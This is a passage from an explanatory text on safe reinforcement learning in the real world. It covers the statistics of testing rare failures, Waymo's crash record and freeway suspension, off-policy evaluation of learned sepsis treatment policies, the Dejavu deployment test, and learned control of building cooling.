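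One reason is that an expensive robot always runs with its built-in controllers switched on, and these can hide its true behaviour. A small example with made-up numbers shows how. Let x be how far a robot leans from upright and u the correction its motors apply. The real robot and a simulator of it follow different rules:

- Real robot: next lean = 1.2x + u
- Simulator: next lean = 0.85x + 0.5u

The built-in controller always applies u = −0.7x. Both rules then give a next lean of 0.5x, so the simulator matches every recorded movement. Suppose a new policy corrects more gently, with u = −0.1x. In the simulator the lean shrinks to 0.8x at each step and the robot recovers, but in reality it grows to 1.1x at each step until the robot falls. The engineers could expose the difference by adding test movements to the controller's corrections, but those movements are themselves exploration on hardware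 and have to be safe.

Domain randomization helps if one of the simulated versions used in training is close enough to the real robot. Recht objects that somebody has to choose the range and probabilities of the variations, and nobody knows the right distribution for something like floor friction. A policy that does well on average may still fail in an unusual version. Testing one error at a time can also make a system look stable when several errors together would make it fail.

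In practice, engineers deploy a robot, see what goes wrong, correct the simulator and train again. Recht concedes that this has worked well so far. It is a reasonable way to teach a humanoid to walk in a laboratory, where a fall mostly damages the robot. But each correction follows a failure in the real world, so some of the exploration happens during deployment instead of training, and nobody may have planned for it. If the robot massages people or works in a crowded kitchen, that failure may be the kind of accident safe exploration was meant to prevent.

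## Driverless cars: how much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

Finding a robot's rare failures before release takes a lot of testing. Driverless cars provide the best public evidence of how much, and US law makes operators report their crashes, so outsiders can check the results. Much of the cars' software learns from recorded driving or consists of hand-written rules, so they are not pure reinforcement learning systems, but the same statistics apply to any system that rarely fails.

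### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to rule out high values of p. At the usual standard, 95% confidence, the tester rules out any value that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

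n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To show that a robot breaks a vase in fewer than one episode in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes with no broken vase. A hundred clean episodes rule out only rates above 3%. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a driverless car does no worse takes 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

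Even a car safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. Over 275 million miles, a car exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in three deaths on average, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A car with half the human death rate would pass 22% of the time, and a car with a tenth of the human rate would pass 74% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage for tests that allow failures. The more failures a test records, the more precisely it measures the failure rate. With x failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the rate, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. If the car's true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test needs 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the difference and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

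| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

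The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers, against which the cars are compared, also changes over time. In the United States it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish a car's safety before its release.

Their calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that engineers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, and that test miles should add to the confidence they already have. As a simplified example, suppose the car's death rate is either half the human rate or double it. After 100 million miles without a death, engineers who started out 90% sure of the lower rate will be 98% sure, while those who started out undecided will be only 84% sure.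 The objection is sound, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the evidence behind the initial 90%. The post also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Average reward takes a few hundred episodes

Suppose an agent earns about 100 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 50. A researcher wants to know its average reward to within 5 points and whether it fails in fewer than one episode in 100,000.

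| | Average reward | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aim, at 95% confidence | Within 5 points of the true average | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Calculation | (1.96 × 50 / 5)² | 3 / 0.00001 |
| Episodes needed | about 384 | about 300,000, all without failure |

Measuring the failure rate takes almost 800 times as many episodes as measuring performance. This supports the claim that safety is harder to measure than performance. The difference comes from how rare failures are, so better benchmark design cannot remove it. Both calculations are for one finished policy, and comparing training methods also requires several seeds.

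Including accidents in the reward doesn't help either. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that gives its car 1 point per mile and takes away 100 million points per accident. A car that has an accident every 10 million miles on average earns an average of −9 points per mile, so the company should not release it. But that car has a 90% chance of completing a million-mile test without an accident, in which case its measured average would be 1 point per mile.

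### When the policy keeps changing

All these calculations assume that the same policy drove every mile. A new version of the software may have new faults, so the old miles count fully only if the update changed nothing that affects safety. If a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every four weeks, each version drives 20 million miles. Even with no deaths, that shows only that the version's death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate.

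A reinforcement learning agent in training changes far more often, sometimes thousands of times a day. The Pong agents that Saunders and colleagues supervised kept attempting catastrophes throughout training, so an hour without an attempt was poor evidence that the next hour would be safe. Statistical testing can therefore support a claim that an agent is safe after training, at great expense, but it can hardly do so for an agent still in training. For that, researchers need a proof or a safeguard that covers every policy the agent might adopt.

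Engineers can argue that a new version is similar enough to the old one for some of the evidence to carry over. This is often reasonable, but mileage alone cannot show that the versions are similar enough. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, combines the miles from all its software versions when it reports its crash rate. According to its safety page, splitting them would weaken the statistics, and the company judges each new release by a separate internal process.

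### Searching for failures

Most random tests cover situations that the system handles easily. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict from the starting conditions how likely an agent was to fail. They then drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

A good agent produces almost no failures for the predictor to learn from. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid, which had to stand without falling, failed about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained the predictor on existing records from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often, which required no extra tests. In a second task, a simulated car had to drive around randomly generated tracks without hitting a wall.

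| Median or estimated number of episodes | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate it within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

In the median case, the predictor found a failure with 198 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Finding the humanoid's first fall took 76 minutes, including 70 to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A simpler method, re-running the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, often worked well too. But one humanoid had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed on others.

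The savings were much smaller for estimating the failure rate, at 14-fold and 34-fold. One failure is enough to prove that an agent can fail, but an estimate has to cover every way of failing in the right proportion. The researchers weighted the results to correct for testing difficult cases too often. Suppose 1% of starting positions are difficult and the tester uses them in half of all tests. They then appear 50 times as often as they should, so each failure from one of them counts as a fiftieth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, can also be used to judge a policy from data that a different policy gathered.

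The method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If training removes the old faults and introduces a new kind, the predictor selects the wrong starting conditions to test. The estimate is still correct on average, provided every possible failure has some chance of being selected, but any single estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside as a safeguard, which at worst doubles the work. They also assume that the tester can choose the starting conditions and knows how often each occurs in normal use, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a public road.

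### Training the traffic to test the car

Starting conditions matter much less in traffic, where danger depends on what other drivers do from moment to moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic instead of the car under test. Most of the simulated cars drove the way ordinary drivers had been recorded driving on real roads. At selected moments, a neural network made one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

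Standard methods struggled to learn this. In a preliminary experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned a reward for causing a crash. Trained with standard PPO, it made no progress, because almost all its experience came from moments when no crash was possible. The researchers then deleted those moments, which made up 99.3% of all steps, and joined up the rest. With this change, which they call dense reinforcement learning, PPO learned to cause crashes. They prove that the deletion makes the learning signal much less noisy without distorting it on average. Rare failures are therefore hard to learn from as well as hard to measure, at least for standard model-free methods.

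The main experiment measured how often a simulated driverless car crashed during 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about once in 310 in the trained traffic. To estimate the ordinary crash rate from the trained traffic, Feng and colleagues weighted each crash by how likely the same events were in ordinary traffic. Estimating that rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 drives in the trained traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic, a reduction of about 2,100-fold. For 25 km drives on a three-lane highway, the reduction was about 940-fold.

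They also tested a real car, a Lincoln running open-source driving software, on two test tracks. The traffic around it was virtual, so it could crash without damaging anything. Reaching the same precision took 156 drives on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in ordinary traffic.

Savings like these would make it practical to test each new version of a car's software separately. The researchers reused the trained traffic, without further training, on a second simulated car and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests. But even 91,000 drives would be far too many to repeat every time a learning agent updates.

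The results also depend on the traffic model. Feng and colleagues can show that their estimate matches the crash rate in simulated ordinary traffic, but they assume that this traffic represents the real road. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimate will be wrong, even if it is precise. The trained traffic must also be able to produce every kind of event that could cause a crash, but the events in this study were limited to moving vehicles on roads of different shapes. Feng and colleagues say a complete test would also need to cover other conditions, including weather, road rules and temporary changes to the road.

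### Waymo's record

Waymo has now driven enough miles to measure injury rates directly. Its safety page compares the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026 with human driving in the same five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
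| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo carried out this analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and its researchers have described their methods in peer-reviewed papers. Waymo estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and it raises the human crash rate to account for them, which makes its own cars look better by comparison. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, which is still far too large to be chance. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 161 million miles would be enough to detect an improvement of just 20% in injuries.

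An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research organisation, also found an improvement. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The reduction for crashes with injuries was 81%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which is close to Waymo's own figure. The data ended in December 2024, and results varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans* reports that the crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, partly because of the small sample there.

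Waymo says that it has not driven enough to judge deaths separately. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that requirement assumes no deaths. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data*, an article on Waymo's crashes, describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car. Waymo may not have been to blame, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver wasn't at fault. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, all driven with the same software.

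### The freeway suspension

Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, because the company has too few freeway miles to compare statistically. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Another Waymo manager warned that construction and police activity can differ on freeways.

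In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026), and later resumed them. On November 5, three of its cars drove into a construction zone in the Bay Area, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo responded by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). A recall filing lists eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (AutoSpies, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, 2026).

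None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so even complete freeway crash statistics would not have included them. The Arizona Daily Star noted that when Waymo paused its freeway rides in May, federal data showed no incidents in Phoenix related to freeway construction. A car that drives among road workers without hitting anyone counts as safe in crash statistics, much as a Safety Gym robot counts as safe when it knocks over a vase that the cost function does not penalize.

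The 82% figure is still good evidence about injuries on city streets, despite the suspension. When the IIHS study appeared in July, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argued in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles and not overreact to one viral video. His warning is fair when applied to crash rates, but the regulator was responding to a repeated fault that crash rates don't measure.

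Three days before the construction-zone incident, Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article, argued that a car can be safer than people on average and still cause serious problems in unusual situations. It proposed making manufacturers identify such situations and demonstrate what the car does in each. This could take far less driving than waiting for them to occur. If a car mishandles one closed lane in 100, a test with 300 closed lanes has a 95% chance of exposing the fault. If the car met a closed lane every 5,000 miles on the road, meeting 300 would take 1.5 million miles. But somebody has to think of including closed lanes in the test. Feng and colleagues' trained traffic would not have exposed this fault, because their simulation had no temporary changes to the road.

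Waymo has continued its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. California's restrictions will remain until the company shows that it has corrected the fault.

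## Sepsis treatment: judging a policy that may not be tried

Waymo can test a new policy on a real road with a specialist behind the wheel. In medicine, a learning system would have to explore by trying doses on sick people, which Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) call "patently unethical" in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system cannot be trained in a simulator first either, because nobody has a trusted one that reproduces how a very ill person responds to drugs over several days. Researchers have only hospital records, which show what doctors chose and what happened to the patients.

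Much of this research concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. When blood pressure falls dangerously low, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much fluid can also harm the organs, and practice varies widely.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a system for choosing these doses in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, using 80% for training. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables, and grouped similar steps into 750 states. Each action combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 choices. The final step earned a reward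 of 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and earlier steps earned nothing.

They then counted how often each action led from one state to another and calculated the best policy for the resulting model. The AI Clinician is therefore model-based, and it never experimented on anyone. As a precaution, the researchers excluded any transition seen fewer than five times.

They tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, with survival in hospital as the outcome. They estimated its value at 84.5 points and the doctors' at 56.9. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Patients whose doses were close to the policy's recommendations had the lowest death rate.

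Converting these scores into death rates shows how large the claimed advantage is. Later rewards count slightly less, so over a typical stay of 14 steps, a death rate of m gives a score of roughly 87 × (1 − 2m). The doctors' score corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who actually died in hospital. The AI Clinician's score corresponds to less than 2%. Even if later rewards counted fully, its score would correspond to about 8%, or about half the actual rate. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years. Better doses of existing drugs might still help, but a gain this large is a reason to examine how they measured it.

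### Importance sampling

Estimating how well a policy would do from data gathered by a different policy is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method is importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used to correct for testing difficult situations too often. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain how it applies to treatment. Each patient's record receives a weight:

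w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, b(a|s) is the same probability for the doctors, and T is the number of steps. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of weight times outcome over all records. If the new policy always picks the same action in a given state, a single disagreement with the doctors makes a record's weight zero, so its outcome doesn't affect the estimate.

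Suppose that at each of 10 steps, the doctors have a 50% chance of choosing the same action as the new policy. The chance that a patient's record matches the policy at every step is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Of 17,083 records, about 17 would remain, each representing 1,024 patients. One more death among the 17 would raise the estimated death rate by six percentage points. Even if none of them died, we could rule out only death rates above about 16%, by the same reasoning as the 3/p rule for driverless cars. That is only slightly below the 19% of patients in the Boston data who died within 90 days.

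| Agreement at each step | Matching records after 10 steps | Matching records after 18 steps (72 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | fewer than 1 |
| 80% | about 1,800 | about 300 |
| 90% | about 6,000 | about 2,600 |

Importance sampling works best for policies that closely match what doctors already do, but those policies can improve treatment the least.

Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem by evaluating a version of their policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time, so that no record has a weight of exactly zero. In the example above, though, each disagreement would still cut a record's weight 99-fold (if the doctors spread their other choices evenly), and the one record in 1,024 that matches every recommendation would carry about 90% of the total weight.

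Gottesman and colleagues measured the loss on real records by training a sepsis policy of the same general kind and testing it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action gave only 167 patients a weight above zero, because doctors often differ from one another.

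Plain importance sampling gave estimates of the policy's value many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights brought the estimates back into range but biased them. The researchers also estimated the value from a model of patients learned from the records and got about 70, even though a score of 50 already meant, with their settings, that no patient died. A simulator built from such records is therefore hard to trust.

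### Why dangerous advice is the least tested

Doctors avoid treatments they believe are dangerous, so the records contain few examples of them. Suppose a new policy withholds vasopressors from patients in deep shock, which doctors do 1% of the time. Only one record in a million would match that advice for three steps in a row. The estimate of the policy's performance would then depend almost entirely on other patients, and the bad advice would hardly affect it.

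Gottesman and colleagues saw this kind of error in their learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so the algorithm rated a nearly untried option above treatments with known poor results. An Atari agent with the same false estimate would correct it after trying the action and losing points, but a policy trained only on records can't try the action.

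A second problem, which more records would not solve, is that doctors act on information the data may not contain. Sicker patients receive more drugs and die more often, so if the records understate how ill someone was, the drugs appear to cause the deaths. Sorting patients into groups can also discard relevant information. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their sorting into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

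The same paper undermines the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation. The graph of deaths against the gap between actual and recommended dose is U-shaped, with its lowest point at zero. Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses were small, and the patients who received much larger doses were the sickest. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Matthieu Komorowski, Leo Celi and Aldo Faisal, co-wrote this critique, which appeared some months before their own paper.

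### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues pointed to a graph in the AI Clinician paper showing that a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the doctors in most of the paper's 500 models. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this policy scores well because it matches only patients who received neither drug, and they are the healthiest. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, so the same bias could not explain its score.

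That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the AI Clinician scored well by withholding treatment. But it also means accepting that the measure can rank an obviously bad policy above the doctors, and it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's recommendations were typical.

Jeter and colleagues also objected that, in the comparison, when a patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly against a new policy that would have acted differently. The reply accepts that little can be inferred where the doctors and the policy disagree, whichever was right, but denies that this favours the AI Clinician. The records cannot resolve this dispute because they contain no outcomes for the untried treatments.

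The third objection concerned the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a dose within a single step. The data for that step may then show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a system could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was quite coarse and called it a compromise with the available data.

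The critics' own experiment was weaker. They rebuilt the method with one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients, and showed one patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. As noted in the reply, this was a different model trained on a fraction of the data, and a single patient is weak evidence about the method.

As reassurance, the reply reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the recommended action. This makes it less likely that the policy recommends treatments doctors never give, but 5% is low for an evaluation. At that rate, only one record in 8,000 would match three recommendations in a row. The reply also reports that the model predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' treatment, compared with an actual 22.5%. This shows that the model reproduces the results of the treatment it was built from, but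 not that it can predict the results of a different one.

Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and called for prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients. The university's announcement, Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, had been more hopeful. In January 2019, Komorowski and colleagues had also published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare with Gottesman and others. The 2018 critique had already recommended keeping new policies close to what doctors do, checking how many records still count, and having clinicians inspect the results.

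### Vasopressin in septic shock, and other recent work

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a much narrower question. Septic shock is sepsis with persistently low blood pressure. Its standard first vasopressor is norepinephrine, and the study examined when to add vasopressin. Each hour, the only choice was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function and other measurements, so the system received feedback before the end of the stay.

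They trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on the records of 628 other patients at those hospitals and 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients at the 227 hospitals, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also tended to recommend starting the drug earlier, when patients were receiving less norepinephrine. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule's recommendation (95% confidence interval, 9 to 27%).

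This is better evidence than the AI Clinician had, because the question is simpler and the result was similar across three outside datasets. But the rule differs most from practice where the records contain the least evidence. Of the 8,884 patients for whom it recommended vasopressin, at least 5,698 never received any. Among 2,362 who did, only 14% started in the hour the rule advised.

The result also lost statistical significance when the analysis used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. The rule's advantage in the 628 California patients, estimated by importance sampling, was 15 points, with a confidence interval from −48 to 129. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could explain the lower death rate if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. A doctor's impression of a patient might be such a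 factor, though the researchers found no direct sign of one in two checks for hidden bias.

They call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not find a significant reduction in deaths, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study.

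A trial of one finished policy is feasible. If 40% of patients die under usual care, a policy that lowers the odds of death by 19% would reduce the death rate to about 35%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 2,900 patients, randomly assigned to the policy or to usual care, and the trial would evaluate only that one policy.

One large trial already addresses the same medical question. The University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes a trial that randomly assigns groups of patients to a lower or a higher threshold for adding vasopressin. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants, a start in February 2024 and a primary completion date of July 2026. Random assignment is acceptable because both thresholds are in common use. The trial can show whether starting vasopressin earlier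 helps on average, but it does not test the learned rule, which adapts its advice to each patient.

Other recent systems have also relied on records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy for steroid doses on one American database and validated it on another. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, used one hospital's records in a simulation study to evaluate a policy for patients with breathing difficulty. They write that, because there was no standard procedure, earlier work often used methods that risk overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations, and they propose one. A 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, still lists the lack of prospective studies showing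 outcomes among the main limits of AI models for sepsis.

### Dejavu: testing a policy before it acts

Importance sampling is more useful when a computer made the original decisions, because the probabilities b(a|s) are then known exactly. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses it in a method called Dejavu. A baseline policy is already running safely in the real system, and engineers train a candidate replacement in a simulator, then freeze it. Dejavu is used to check whether the candidate's average cost would stay within the limit, using only episodes run by the baseline.

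The method first multiplies the cost at each step by a weight for the decisions made so far. This weight, which is capped, is high if the candidate policy would have been more likely than the baseline to make those decisions. The method then adds up the weighted costs in each episode and scales the total to between 0 and 1. The average of this scaled total, Y, across episodes estimates the candidate's cost.

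The test then works like a series of bets against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each episode multiplies it by

1 + λ(m − Y),

where m is the cost limit on the same scale and λ is the size of the bet. If the candidate's true average cost is above the limit, the bets are unfavourable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the candidate is safe. With m = 0.5, λ = 1 and a cost of 0.2 in every episode, the money grows by 30% each time and passes 20 after 12 episodes.

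The word "ever" means the test is anytime-valid, so engineers using Dejavu can check the results as often as they like and stop as soon as the candidate passes. Doing this with an ordinary test would lead them to approve too many unsafe candidates.

Dejavu also covers an unlimited series of updates. Updates were a difficulty for driverless cars, because miles driven with old software may not count for new software. Dejavu divides a total error allowance of 7.5% among all future tests, in shares that shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds the total. Another 2.5% covers the chance that the first policy was unsafe, so the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%. Unlike methods that try to shrink the sim-to-real gap and then trust the result, Dejavu keeps its guarantee even when the simulator is inaccurate, though an inaccurate simulator tends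 to produce candidates that need more data or fail.

Tangri and Calliess tested it in three settings, with 20 seeds each. In all three, the "real" system was a second simulation with less favourable properties than the one used for training.

| Setting | What incurs cost | Average steps of real-system data used | Share of weight left after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated running robot | Exceeding 3.21 metres per second | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
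| Point robot reaching goals | Entering a hazard | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| Crossing a 4 × 4 frozen lake | Stepping on an icy tile | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its allowance of unsafe deployments in every setting and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. CPO, trained directly in the "real" system, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

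The guarantee assumes that costs have a known maximum, that the first policy is safe, and that nobody trains or chooses a candidate using data from the current baseline. It also assumes that episodes are independent, with the same range of starting conditions, and that the system doesn't change over time. Finally, the weights must never exceed the cap, so the last column of the table should read 1. It was lower in all three settings, and weight lost to the cap makes a candidate look safer than it is. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover these experiments, although separate test episodes confirmed the results.

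Dejavu also needs a lot of data. With the running robot's settings, even a candidate with zero cost would need at least 427 episodes of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. To keep the weights small, training penalizes candidates for departing from the baseline, much as Gottesman and colleagues advised for medicine. As a result, the policy improves in small steps.

In a hospital, the baseline would be the doctors' own treatment decisions. Nobody knows the exact probability that a doctor will choose a given dose, so researchers would have to estimate it from records that may omit what the doctor saw at the bedside. Errors in these estimates would distort every weight, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

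## Cooling systems and fusion reactors: where learned control reached real plants

A cooling plant usually has an automatic controller already, and its operators can switch back to it if a new policy performs badly, whereas a hospital cannot take back a bad dose. This is why cooling systems have given reinforcement learning some of its clearest successes on real equipment. Those successes count against any claim that experiments on real equipment are too dangerous to run.

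### Google's data centres

Data centres use pumps, chillers and cooling towers to remove the heat their servers produce. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind and Google trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict a data centre's energy efficiency. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that recommended settings would not break operating limits. In a live test, following the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

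At first, human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out, but they found this too laborious. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a version that controls the equipment directly. Every five minutes it reads the sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination to the plant. Over nine months, its improvement in efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. This was measured against the plant's past performance, not against the old controller running over the same period, so changes in equipment or workload may explain some of the gain.

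It is debatable whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves the system out because no public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control, which forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. The survey includes a later system for commercial buildings, although that system's developers describe its core algorithm as similar to Google's.

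### Two commercial buildings

That later system came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests at a university and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the system chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running.

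Each test lasted three months, with the learned policy and Trane's rule-based controller running the plant on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned policy used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less in the other building. These savings are smaller than Google's but come from a fairer comparison. They may understate the savings at an average plant, because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand.

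The system uses ten neural networks that start from different random weights. For each possible action, they predict energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensor readings will reach. At every decision, the software generates about 100,000 permitted actions and discards any that fail this test:

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

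Suppose the chilled water may not exceed 45°F (about 7°C). If the networks' predictions for an action average 44.8°F with a standard deviation of 0.1°F, the sum is 44.9°F and the software keeps the action. If they average 44.5°F with a standard deviation of 0.7°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the software discards the action because the predictions vary too much.

In 95% of decisions, the system then picks the action with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In the other 5%, it explores by favouring actions that look promising but uncertain, which meant about 14 exploratory actions a day in plants that people depended on.

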